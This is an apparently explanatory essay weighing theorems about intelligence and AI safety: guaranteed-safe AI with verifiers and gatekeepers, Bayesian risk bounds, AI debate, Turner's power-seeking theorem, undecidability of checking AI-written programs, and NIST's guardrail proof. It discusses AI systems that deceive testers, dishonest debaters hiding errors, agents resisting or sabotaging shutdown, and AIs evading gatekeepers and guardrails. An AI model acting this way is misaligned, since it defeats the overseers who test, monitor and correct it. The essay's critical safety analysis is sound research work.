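Conor Heins and Lancelot Da Costa accepted in their reply that a physical boundary doesn't always produce a Markov blanket, and they worked out when it does for a class of systems that includes some nonlinear ones. Friston and colleagues later restated the principle in terms of whole trajectories, which avoids the need for a steady state. These replies support a narrower claim than the original, which was about any persisting system. Its defenders have to show that real organisms meet the conditions, and an organism without the required blanket would be evidence against this.

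### Intelligence as work per unit of information

Fagan (2026), in *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence*, defines intelligence as a physical efficiency:

χ = goal-directed work / information irreversibly processed.

Processing is irreversible when it merges states so that nobody could recover the earlier one, as when a computer resets its memory. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit at room temperature releases at least 3 × 10^−21 joules of heat. The theory measures information in nats, each equal to about 1.44 bits.

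The work includes every physical change the agent causes, compared with what would have happened if it had been passive. A dropped match that starts a forest fire would therefore score very highly. Fagan adds a version that counts only work towards a goal, but someone outside the system has to specify that goal.

An observer must also decide which physical states to treat as distinct. Suppose a thermostat uses 1 watt and switches on a boiler once an hour, releasing 10 kilowatt-hours. If the observer counts only the one-bit decision, the thermostat's score is about 52 million joules per nat. Counting all the heat the thermostat gives off in that hour brings the total to about 9 × 10^23 nats and lowers the score by a factor of 10^24.

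Fagan's rule is to choose the boundary and description that maximise both intelligence and "consciousness", defined as the same work divided by the information processed reversibly. Nobody can check every boundary of a real system, and the choice that maximises one ratio may not maximise the other.

With these choices fixed, we can compare a person and a computer. Suppose both write the same email, so the work is the same. If the observer counts all heat and the temperatures are similar, the scores depend only on energy use. A 20-watt brain uses 12,000 joules in ten minutes, while a 700-watt processor uses 7,000 in ten seconds, so the processor scores higher. Including the person's whole body would widen the processor's lead, but including a share of the energy used to train the model could reverse the result. The measure is then little more than energy efficiency, which engineers already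 know how to measure.

Fagan's simulations don't settle whether the measure works across systems, because they replace work with substitutes such as classification accuracy, which need not be comparable between systems. One simulation compares how well an oscillator and a digital circuit tell frequencies apart. Both were perfectly accurate, and the oscillator scored about 1,000 times higher. But the digital circuit's score relied on a formula for how often an idealised counter resets, not on measurements of a real circuit. Building both circuits would test the claimed advantage, which would be wrong if the digital one used less energy at the same accuracy.

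The theory also recovers known equations for quantum measurement and gravity, but by Lakatos's test this counts little in its favor. In the quantum case, the formula for the rate at which a detector destroys interference contains an unspecified constant, although Fagan writes that this rate is not a free parameter.

The most striking claim is that physics biases intelligent systems towards preserving themselves. The argument is a comparison between two systems that do the same work, one of which destroys internal structures and later has to rebuild them. Suppose each does 1,000 units of work, and the score is work divided by nats. If the system that keeps its structures needs 100 nats, it scores 10. If the other also has to rebuild 100 one-bit memories, it needs 169 nats and scores 5.9.

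This result assumes that keeping a memory requires no dissipation and that destroying it never lets a system do more work. Fagan acknowledges elsewhere that holding a stable oscillation against noise requires continuous dissipation. If keeping the 100 memories took 80 nats, discarding and rebuilding them would be more efficient. The second system's score would also rise to 11.8 if discarding the memories let it do twice the work.

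Even without these problems, the comparison would show only that one system is more efficient, not that systems tend to become efficient. To support that further claim, Fagan relies on a conjecture that strongly driven systems come to favour whatever runs down energy gradients faster, and lists its proof as future work. The conjecture concerns a rate, while χ is a ratio, so a wasteful furnace can run down a gradient quickly and still score badly on χ. The structures in the argument are also memories that a task requires, and preserving those is different from resisting shutdown. An experimenter could evolve simulated agents with metered energy use. If the agents regularly discarded useful memories that took less energy to keep than to rebuild, that would count against the bias.

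### A limit theory of foundation models

Shu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *A Limit Theory of Foundation Models*, study performance E as a function of the amount of data N, the model size P and the number of training steps K. They define emergent intelligence as the existence of a limit, "in any sense", as all three grow forever. A scaling law is any function δ for which

|E(N, P, K) − E(∞, ∞, ∞)| ≤ δ(N, P, K).

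These definitions exclude only curves that never converge. A classifier that answers "cat" to every image has the same accuracy at every size, so its accuracy has a limit and it counts as showing emergent intelligence. Every converging curve also has a scaling law, even one that falls as 1/ln N or in irregular steps, because one can choose the gap between the curve and its limit as δ.

The theorems state more specifically that, under further assumptions, the gap is at most a constant times (N^(−1/2) + P^(−1/2) + β^K), where β is below 1. Shu and colleagues describe this as consistent with the scaling laws that Kaplan's and Hoffmann's teams measured. But the bound requires the gap to shrink at least this fast in the long run. With 1,000 times the data, the data term shrinks 32-fold, while an excess loss with the corrected Chinchilla exponent of 0.37 shrinks only 13-fold. If that exponent persisted,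 the excess loss would eventually exceed the bound, however large the bound's constant. The measured exponents are therefore evidence that real language models do not satisfy the theorem's assumptions. For example, the term for training steps, β^K, assumes a loss shaped like a single bowl, which is false for deep networks.

The theory's claim about very deep networks is easier to test. Its central quantity, the Lip number, is the long-run factor by which a block of layers stretches differences between inputs when applied repeatedly. Differences die out if this number is below 1 and can grow without bound if it is above 1. Shu and colleagues prove that, under regularity conditions, an infinitely deep network has a limit exactly when the later blocks have Lip numbers of at most 1 and converge fast enough to a common block. They conclude that GPT-2-like models, which normalise activations before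 each operation, can have a limit, while GPT-1-like models, which normalise afterwards, have an infinite Lip number.

They trained a billion-parameter model of each design on 20 billion tokens. The GPT-2-like model averaged 47.6% on 13 benchmarks and the GPT-1-like model 34.9%. In another experiment, on models with 6 to 96 layers, the GPT-1-like models became unstable. These results agree with the theory, but engineers already knew that normalising first makes deep transformers easier to train, so the test was not severe.

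The infinite Lip number is also a doubtful explanation for the instability. Attention has a finite Lip number under Shu and colleagues' own formula when its inputs are bounded. Each block of a GPT-1-like model ends by normalising its output, so every later block receives bounded inputs. In 2022 Hongyu Wang and colleagues trained 1,000-layer transformers that also normalise at the end of each block, by rescaling some connections and initial weights. This suggests that the instability is a training problem that engineers can fix.

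To check whether blocks converge, Shu and colleagues took activations from inside five published models and fed them separately to every layer. Later layers changed them very little, except for the last few. But the results could look similar if each layer added a small correction to a large running total, even if the corrections never shrank toward zero. A stricter test would measure whether the change from one layer to the next shrinks fast enough that the changes would add up to a finite total over infinitely many layers. If the change levelled off as models got deeper, that would count against the theory.

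### Belief states inside transformers

A theory of optimal prediction has given experimenters something much more definite to look for. Suppose a hidden machine is always in state A, B or C. At each step it has a 90% chance of staying where it is and a 5% chance of moving to each of the others. It then prints a letter, which matches its state 85% of the time. An observer who sees only the letters can use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each state. If the states start out equally likely, seeing the letter A changes their probabilities to 85%, 7.5% and 7.5%. If B comes next, they become 36%, 59% and 5%. These probabilities are the observer's belief state, and they provably contain everything in the past letters that helps to predict future ones.

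Three probabilities that add up to one correspond to a point in a triangle. The points for all possible sequences form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. Adam Shai and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, predicted that this fractal would appear inside a transformer trained only to guess the next letter. To derive this prediction from the theorem, they also had to hypothesize that training produces a nearly optimal predictor and that weighted sums of its activations give the belief state.

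They trained a small transformer on such sequences and recorded its residual stream, the list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to. They then used linear regression to find the weighted sums of these numbers that best matched the calculated belief states. The resulting points reproduced the fractal, which was absent before training and became sharper during training.

One rival explanation is that the regression created the pattern. Mapping 64 activations to a point in a triangle takes 130 fitted numbers, far too few to fit an arbitrary arrangement of the 59,049 possible ten-letter sequences. However, belief states depend mostly on the last few letters, so a network that encoded only those could produce a rough copy of the pattern. The comparison with the untrained network makes this less likely.

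The network might also represent only its prediction of the next letter. In the three-state example, the probabilities for the next letter determine the belief state exactly, so the fractal doesn't show which of the two the network represents. Shai and colleagues therefore used a second process, which repeatedly prints two random bits and then a third that is 1 only if they differ. Some belief states in this process agree about the next bit but disagree about later ones, and the transformer represented them differently. The pattern appeared only when the researchers combined activations from several layers. That is reasonable, since the last layer only has to predict the next bit, but it gave them another choice, which layers to use.

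A pattern that researchers can read out of a network may still play no part in its calculations. Mateusz Piotrowski and colleagues addressed part of this problem in 2025. A single attention layer can't update a belief one letter at a time, because it processes all earlier letters at once. Piotrowski and colleagues changed the equations to allow for this, then derived both a different pattern for the first layer and how much attention each letter should receive. Trained transformers matched both predictions, so the revision was progressive by Lakatos's test. Researchers could test directly whether a network uses its belief state by altering that state and checking whether the network's guesses change as Bayes' rule requires.

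In 2026 Shai and colleagues compared two ways a network could represent several hidden machines. Five independent three-state machines need 242 numbers if the network stores one joint belief, but only ten if it stores a separate belief for each machine. The two representations should have different geometries, and transformers learned the compact one when the machines were independent. When the machines were not independent, transformers still tended towards the compact representation early in training, even though it made their predictions worse. The theory of optimal prediction alone does not predict this early tendency.

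These experiments support a theory of what a good predictor represents, which is much narrower than a theory of intelligence. They also depend on artificial data. Nobody knows the hidden process behind ordinary text or can therefore calculate the pattern that a commercial language model should contain. With artificial data, it would be easy to recognise a contrary result, in which a transformer had nearly the lowest possible loss but its activations failed to reproduce the predicted pattern on sequences held out from the regression.

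## Judging a theorem about AI safety

People use some theorems about AI safety to argue that a method will keep a system safe, and others to argue that AI systems will tend to seek power or that nobody can ever secure them. Either kind of theorem applies to a real system only if its assumptions are true of that system. A reader who asks a developer to justify the assumptions behind a safety guarantee should ask the same of someone who uses a theorem to warn of danger.

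### A world model, a specification and a verifier

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) proposed a family of methods for giving AI systems quantitative safety guarantees. They argue that testing is not enough for powerful systems, because testers can miss serious failures and a deceptive system might behave well only when it recognises a test. Their alternative has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a certificate that the AI, or one of its outputs, meets the specification according to the world model. The AI can remain a black box if a gatekeeper blocks every action that lacks a valid certificate.

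Each part can be more or less rigorous, and Dalrymple and colleagues set out a scale for each:

| Part | Lowest level | An intermediate level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | None, so assumptions stay hidden in the training data | 3: causal models that human experts have fully audited | 5: none needed, because the specification must hold in every possible world |
| Specification (0–7) | None | 3: hand-written rules for limited properties | 7: everything people might want, in all contexts |
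| Verifier (0–10) | No quantitative guarantee | 4: automated attacks that see only inputs and outputs | 10: a proven limit on the chance of failure, with a proof short enough for people to check |

A high level on one scale doesn't make up for a low level on another. For example, a perfect proof about an inaccurate world model provides little evidence about the world. Dalrymple and colleagues say that strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above, where the remaining uncertainty has a known limit. But their definition of a guarantee also includes estimates that would converge on the right answer with unlimited computing power. Such an estimate can be badly wrong at any given moment, so a buyer offered "guaranteed safe AI" should ask for the level of all three parts.

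### What the proof covers in a physical example

Suppose a warehouse robot must never be moving when it touches a person. In the engineers' world model, the robot travels at no more than 2 metres per second, its brakes slow it by at least 2 metres per second every second, braking starts within 0.2 seconds of a detection, and people approach at no more than 1.6 metres per second.

The robot then travels at most 0.4 metres before the brakes act and 1 metre while they do. It stops within 1.2 seconds, during which a person can cover 1.92 metres, for a total of 3.32 metres. If the sensor detects everyone who comes within 3.5 metres, and the robot brakes every time it detects someone, the robot will have stopped before any contact. This is a theorem, and a verifier could check that the robot's software issues the braking command every time.

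No proof can establish the limits. On a wet floor, the brakes might slow the robot by only 1 metre per second every second. The robot would then need 2.2 seconds to stop, and the safe distance would be 5.92 metres, so it could hit someone even though the proof is correct. A person might also run, or step out from behind a shelf one metre away. Engineers have to support each limit with measurements, such as braking trials on wet floors and tests of the sensor in the real warehouse.

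Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to combine the proof with the measurements. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, the specification holds for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. A robot that makes ten decisions a second makes 288,000 in an eight-hour shift, so with an ε of one in a million, the guarantee for a whole shift is only 75%. A 99.9% guarantee would require an ε of about 3.5 in a billion, and by the 3/n rule, establishing that would take about 860 million independent tests without an error. The true risk of a collision would be much lower than the risk of a model error, because most errors would happen when nobody is near. But the proof doesn't cover the moments when the model is wrong, and only further measurement can show how dangerous they are.

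### Whether anyone can model an open setting

In 2024 Andrew Dickson objected that such a world model is out of reach for the AI threats that matter most, because they involve human bodies, minds and societies. Formal verification of the Perseverance Mars rover's landing software, for example, covered errors in the code but not the physical landing. Dickson also doubted that AI would help in time. He expected it to be useful for finding proofs but saw little sign that it could supply the models and the data they need. Even with a valid proof about a machine, a buyer can't easily tell whether a given machine is the one the proof describes.

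Zac Hatfield-Dodds complained that supporters cite powerful AI in the open world to explain why the approach matters, but cite closed and well-understood domains to explain why it is feasible. He also thought that monitoring a system in use was an excellent idea, but that it would be pointless if the guarantee were real.

Nora Ammann, a co-author of the proposal, replied in 2025 that a world model can be a sound over-approximation instead of an exact description. Such a model allows for everything that might happen and perhaps for much that can't. The robot's engineers used one when they assumed that people might approach at any speed up to 1.6 metres per second and didn't try to predict where anyone would walk. Ammann added that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that this one at least makes them explicit. If a monitor detects that an assumption has failed,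 the system can switch to a simpler and safer controller.

The two sides disagreed most clearly about DNA synthesis. Dickson argued that proving a DNA sequence harmless would require simulating whole human bodies for years, whereas in 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. Dalrymple and colleagues had also suggested something much easier, a machine that provably cannot make certain listed pathogens. That is mostly a claim about software and hardware. Biologists would still have to judge whether the list includes every dangerous sequence, because the proof doesn't establish that. Ammann proposed to go further by blocking any viral sequence whose proteins might let it enter human cells, which would also block some useful gene therapies. This is a reasonable over-approximation for viruses, but it doesn't cover a gene for a toxin, which can do harm without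 any virus.

In reply, Ammann largely concedes the objection about language, and does not consider the approach promising for making chatbots safe because nobody can formally specify safety in so open a domain. Ammann recommends it instead for systems such as electrical grids and supply chains. Hatfield-Dodds's point about monitoring is weaker. A guarantee that assumes a dry floor is more useful when a monitor checks the floor, although how reliably the monitor detects a wet floor again has to be measured.

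The main test of the proposal so far is Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) that began in mid-2024 and ends in late 2027. ARIA's *Funded projects* gives its budget as £59 million. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) reports that Dalrymple, then the programme's director, cancelled a plan to fund a dedicated machine-learning team because ordinary frontier models were likely to acquire the necessary skills anyway. The £18 million set aside for that work went to tools for modelling and verification, according to Ammann's revised programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026). The programme had also hoped to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind gatekeepers, but Ammann now considers timely international agreement less likely. The first applications are in cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration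 was a verified firewall for the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

ARIA attributes these changes to the speed of AI progress, not to the critics. But the changes move the programme towards software, where a world model is easiest to get right. AI has since written proofs about compiled programs on a scale that neither side could take for granted in 2024. The remaining difficulty is the one Dickson identified. Ammann writes that as proofs become easy to produce, trust comes to depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them. A regulator could rely on this kind of proof for a firewall, provided someone has checked the specification and the hardware. For a machine that works among people, the regulator should ask for a list of every assumption in the world model and the measurements that support each one.

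### A risk bound for a cautious Bayesian

Often several theories about the world fit the data, and nobody knows which is right. In 2024 Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proved a bound on risk for this situation. Their predictor gives each theory in a list a prior probability, then uses Bayes' rule to update it to a posterior probability as data arrive.

Bad luck in the data may make the true theory look unlikely for a while, but the theorem limits how unlikely it can look. With probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior of the true theory stays at or above δ times its prior, however much data arrives. For example, if its prior is at least 1% and δ is 5%, then with probability at least 95% its posterior stays at or above 0.05%. A guardrail can therefore find the theory that predicts the most harm from a proposed action, among all theories with a posterior of at least 0.05%, and treat that prediction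 as an upper limit on the true risk.

The proof takes the probability of the data so far under the weighted average of all the theories and divides it by their probability under the true theory. This ratio starts at 1, and its expected value stays at 1 as data come in. Because the ratio also can't be negative, it has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The true theory's posterior is its prior divided by this ratio, so the posterior has at most a 5% chance of ever falling to a twentieth of the prior. The data need not be i.i.d., so the result applies more widely than the papaya theorem.

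The bound can be very conservative. Suppose that theory A has a posterior of 90% and predicts a 0.1% chance of harm, B has 9.9% and predicts 1%, and C has 0.1% and predicts 40%. The average prediction is 0.23%, but the guardrail has to use 40%. The bound also becomes more conservative as the true theory's prior shrinks. If that theory takes 100 bits to describe and has a prior of 2^−100, the cut-off falls to about 4 × 10^−32. For almost any action, some theory above that level will predict disaster, so the bound becomes vacuous.

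The key assumption is that the true theory is on the list, with at least the stated prior, and that the predictor computes its posteriors correctly. A neural network would only approximate them. An experimenter can test the whole assumption by fixing a rival predictor in advance and having both forecast the same events. If the assumption holds with a prior of at least 1%, there is at most a 5% chance that the rival will ever have assigned the events so far 2,000 times as much probability as the Bayesian predictor did. If that happens, at least one part of the assumption is probably false.

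Passing this test wouldn't show that the guardrail can recognise a catastrophe. Two theories may make the same predictions about everything that has happened so far but different predictions about an action that nobody has tried. For now, a developer could use the bound as a reason to block an action that is dangerous according to some plausible theory. A low bound is a much weaker reason to allow an action, because the list may lack the theory that predicts the harm.

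### Guarantees for debate between AI systems

In the proposals above, a formal specification defines what is safe. Another approach relies on human judgement, which fails when a task is too large for anyone to check. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues suggested that two AI systems could debate the answer in front of a human judge, each pointing out the other's errors.

A simple version shows why this might work. One debater writes out a calculation with a million steps, and the other names one step as wrong. The judge checks only that step. If the final answer is false, at least one step must be wrong, and an honest opponent who repeats the calculation will find it. Under the original theory, the honest debater sometimes had to do exponentially more work than the task required. In 2023 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras designed debates in which the honest side can win with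 work that grows only polynomially with the task, even against an opponent who does exponentially more. Some steps may be human judgements with a random element, as long as small changes in their probabilities don't change the final answer much.

This assumes that the judge is reliable on single steps. A judge who is wrong about 1% of steps would misjudge around 10,000 in a million, and a dishonest debater needs only one of them. An experiment should therefore compare the judge's accuracy on steps the debaters choose with its accuracy on random steps. If accuracy is much lower on the chosen steps, the assumption is false for the steps that decide the debate.

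A dishonest debater can also hide an error that nobody can find. Suppose an argument has 100 parts that must all be true, and the debater knows that one is probably false but not which. The honest opponent can see that something is wrong without being able to identify a faulty part. In 2025 Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed a protocol for this problem. One system, the prover, splits its claim into parts, and another, the estimator, gives each part a probability. The prover can win only by showing that one of these estimates is wrong. In the example, the estimator can give every part a probability of 99%. The whole claim is then only 37% likely if the parts are independent, and the prover has no clear mistake to attack.

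The same defence would defeat an honest prover whose 100 parts are all true, if nobody can distinguish the estimator's 99% from certainty. The guarantee therefore requires a stable argument, one whose conclusion changes little when each estimate changes slightly. A conclusion that rests on the majority of 100 independent observations is stable, but a long chain in which every step must hold is not. Researchers could collect correct arguments about, say, the safety of computer code, shift each estimate by one percentage point and measure how much the conclusions change. If most important arguments were unstable, the theorem would still be true but would seldom apply.

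Both results show that an honest strategy can win, but they don't show that training will produce one, which a developer needs to know before relying on the winner. One could test this by training debaters on problems with known answers, hiding the answers from the judge and making the problems steadily harder. If false answers won more often as the problems got harder, that would count against using debate on problems whose answers nobody knows. The theorems are a good guide to designing debates, but until there are results from such tests, a regulator shouldn't accept a debate's verdict as a certificate of safety.

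### Why most reward functions favour keeping options open

*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), by Alexander Turner and colleagues, proves a theorem that people often cite as evidence that advanced AI will resist being switched off. Unlike Fagan's claim that physics favours self-preservation, the theorem rests only on a counting argument.

Suppose an agent can either switch itself off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and then choose between outcomes A, B and C. The four outcomes have the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 in some order. There are 24 possible orders, and "off" has the highest reward in six of them. In the other 18, the best policy is to stay on. Staying on is more likely to be best because it leads to more outcomes, not because the agent values survival for itself.

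The general theorem covers larger decision problems with the right symmetry. If one option's outcomes include a copy of everything another option offers, then for any reward function, at least half of the ways of reshuffling its rewards among the outcomes make the first option at least as good. Turner and colleagues define the power of a position as how well an agent can do from it, averaged over many possible goals. If each reward in the example is a random number between 0 and 1, the best available reward averages 0.75 after staying on and 0.5 after switching off.

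"Most reward functions" therefore means most reshufflings, but developers don't choose reward functions at random. A developer who rewards the agent for switching off on request deliberately chooses one of the six orders that favour being off. The count also depends on which outcomes the modeller treats as different. If the model distinguished five ways of being off, such as by the message left on the screen, "off" would be best in five cases out of eight.

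Another gap is that the theorem describes optimal policies, and trained networks aren't optimal. In 2022 Turner and Prasad Tadepalli extended the result to many other ways of making decisions, provided that changing their parameters can redirect them from one outcome to another. The extended result doesn't require perfect optimisation, but it still counts parameter settings, while the risk from a real system depends on which settings training tends to produce.

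Researchers could measure that directly by training many agents on varied goals that don't mention shutdown, in worlds that offer one, three or seven outcomes to an agent that stays on. With random rewards, by the counting argument, 50%, 75% and 88% of agents should avoid shutdown. If the rate among trained agents rose in a similar way, the theorem would be a useful guide to training as well. If the rate stayed flat, any resistance to shutdown would need another explanation. Researchers should then repeat the experiment with agents trained to accept shutdown, since a careful developer would deploy agents of that kind.

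A single model that sabotages its own off switch would be a serious finding, but the model might have learned the behaviour from stories about robots, so the finding would be weak evidence about the theorem. A regulator can reasonably cite the theorem as a reason to require shutdown tests, but the theorem doesn't give the probability that a particular system will fail them.

### Undecidability and the programs a checker can still clear

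Others warn that nobody can verify AI at all, and they usually start from the halting problem. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no method can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. If such a method existed, someone could write a program that applies it to its own code and then does the opposite of what the method predicts.

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) applies this to a gatekeeper that reads programs written by an AI and decides which may run. Suppose one action is forbidden, such as opening a safe. For any computation, there is a program that runs it and then opens the safe if it finishes. The program is harmless exactly when the computation runs forever, so a gatekeeper that judged all such programs correctly would solve the halting problem.

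Anyone who runs a program that violates this rule for long enough will see the safe open, but no finite amount of watching proves that the safe will stay shut. One of Pérez-Acle's example programs checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens the safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. According to Goldbach's conjecture, which remains unproven, no such number exists. The program passed tests of up to a million steps, but certifying it as safe would require proving the conjecture. For two other rules, that a program must never leak a secret and that it must eventually answer every request, there is no general method of confirming either compliance or violation.

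The theorem rules out a single method that is right about every program, but it is still possible to verify some programs. For example, a program that loads the number 5 and returns it obviously never opens the safe, and this can be proved. The machine-checked proofs that many software libraries never crash are consistent with Turing's result because they only need to cover those libraries.

A gatekeeper can also refuse any program it cannot prove safe. Linux does this with small programs that extend its core, which it runs only if an automatic verifier can prove them safe. The verifier rejects some safe programs, and Pérez-Acle proves that every correct verifier must fail to certify some. The proof uses a program that searches for a certificate of its own safety and, if it finds one, opens a vault, which counts as unsafe. If the verifier certified this program, the program would open the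 vault, so a correct verifier never certifies it. The search then goes on forever and the vault stays shut, so the program is safe but that verifier cannot certify it. The program needs to be only slightly longer than the verifier.

The drawbacks of a refusal policy have to be measured. Pérez-Acle ran all 483,641 valid programs of up to four instructions in a small test language, and the certification methods cleared 98.2% of them as safe without a mistake. Among 2.2 million longer random programs, some broke the rule too late for an eight-step test to catch, but a 128-step test caught every violation. However, an AI trying to get past the gatekeeper wouldn't write random programs. Against such an AI, the developer relies on the refusals for protection, and the number to measure is the share of useful programs that the gatekeeper refuses.

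Every question about a real computer is decidable in principle because the computer is finite, but the answer can take too long to compute. If the rule covers only the first T steps, a gatekeeper can run the program for T steps and check whether it breaks the rule. Pérez-Acle proves that, under mild conditions, no checker that is always right can do much better than this on every program. A program with m bits of memory can pass through 2^m states, so with even a few hundred bits, running through them all would take longer than the age of the universe. A single pass through a neural network raises no halting problem, because it always takes a fixed number of operations. The obstacle there is the number of cases, as the earlier competition results showed.

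Rule-makers can avoid part of the problem by wording requirements so that a short record of what the program did can confirm them. "Call the audit system before writing anything" can be confirmed this way, and nothing the program does later can change the result, whereas "Never send data to an outsider" applies to everything the program will ever do. Pérez-Acle recommends requirements of the first kind where possible. They are easier to certify, but a program that calls the audit system may still do harm afterwards, so a monitor or a restricted list of permitted programs has to guard against that harm.

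### The NIST proof about guardrails

In June 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced a mathematical proof that AI guardrails, the filters and rules that block forbidden requests, can never be fully secure. Its author, Apostol Vassilev, told NIST that "there is no finite set of guardrails that is universally robust". The announcement describes the proof as an extension of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem of 1931, which showed that no fixed, consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic can prove every true statement of arithmetic. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025), the underlying paper, later appeared in the journal IEEE Security & Privacy.

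The paper uses Gregory Chaitin's version of Gödel's theorem, which concerns the shortest program that prints a given text. The unprovable statement in Vassilev's theorem is "every algorithm that outputs x is of length > n", where x is a forbidden prompt. Suppose n is a million bits. A program can search all prompts and proofs until it finds a proof of this statement for some prompt, and then print that prompt. The program needs about 20 bits to record n and perhaps 10,000 for everything else. If it succeeded, a program of about 10,020 bits would have printed a text that was proved to need more than a million. So no correct checker can prove the statement for any prompt, although it is true of infinitely many.

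This argument is sound as a result about the lengths of programs, but a guardrail only has to decide whether to block a prompt, not prove anything about the shortest program that prints it. Vassilev concludes that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy, but this doesn't follow, because the theorem also holds for guardrails that no prompt can evade. One example is a guardrail that blocks every prompt, though it is useless. Another is a text search that enforces a policy forbidding prompts that contain the word "bomb".

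A second theorem covers real systems, which accept prompts only up to a certain length. In one of the proof's two cases, the statement about program length is false for every forbidden prompt. A correct checker should find no proof of a false statement, so this case isn't a limitation, although Vassilev counts it in favour of the theorem because the checker finds no proof.

If a company published a proof of the same form that its guardrails always work, a regulator would ask where the formal statement mentions a harmful prompt getting through. The warning has to meet the same standard. An argument like Pérez-Acle's would come closer, since it could show that no guardrail perfectly separates harmful requests from harmless ones for an AI that can run arbitrary programs. But a guardrail could err by blocking too much rather than by letting harmful requests through. The word filter illustrates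 the more practical difficulty that nobody can formally define which requests are harmful. People can phrase a dangerous request as a poem, a story or a professional enquiry, and a filter that blocked all of these would block many innocent users.

NIST recommends continually searching for new attacks, updating guardrails against them and preparing to limit the damage when one succeeds. The record of successful attacks supports this advice without any theorem, and Vassilev cites recent tests in which prompt-based attacks on AI agents almost always succeeded. Developers should follow the advice and budget for it permanently. Regulators can require the same, but should judge whether a particular guardrail is adequate by how it performs against skilled attackers.
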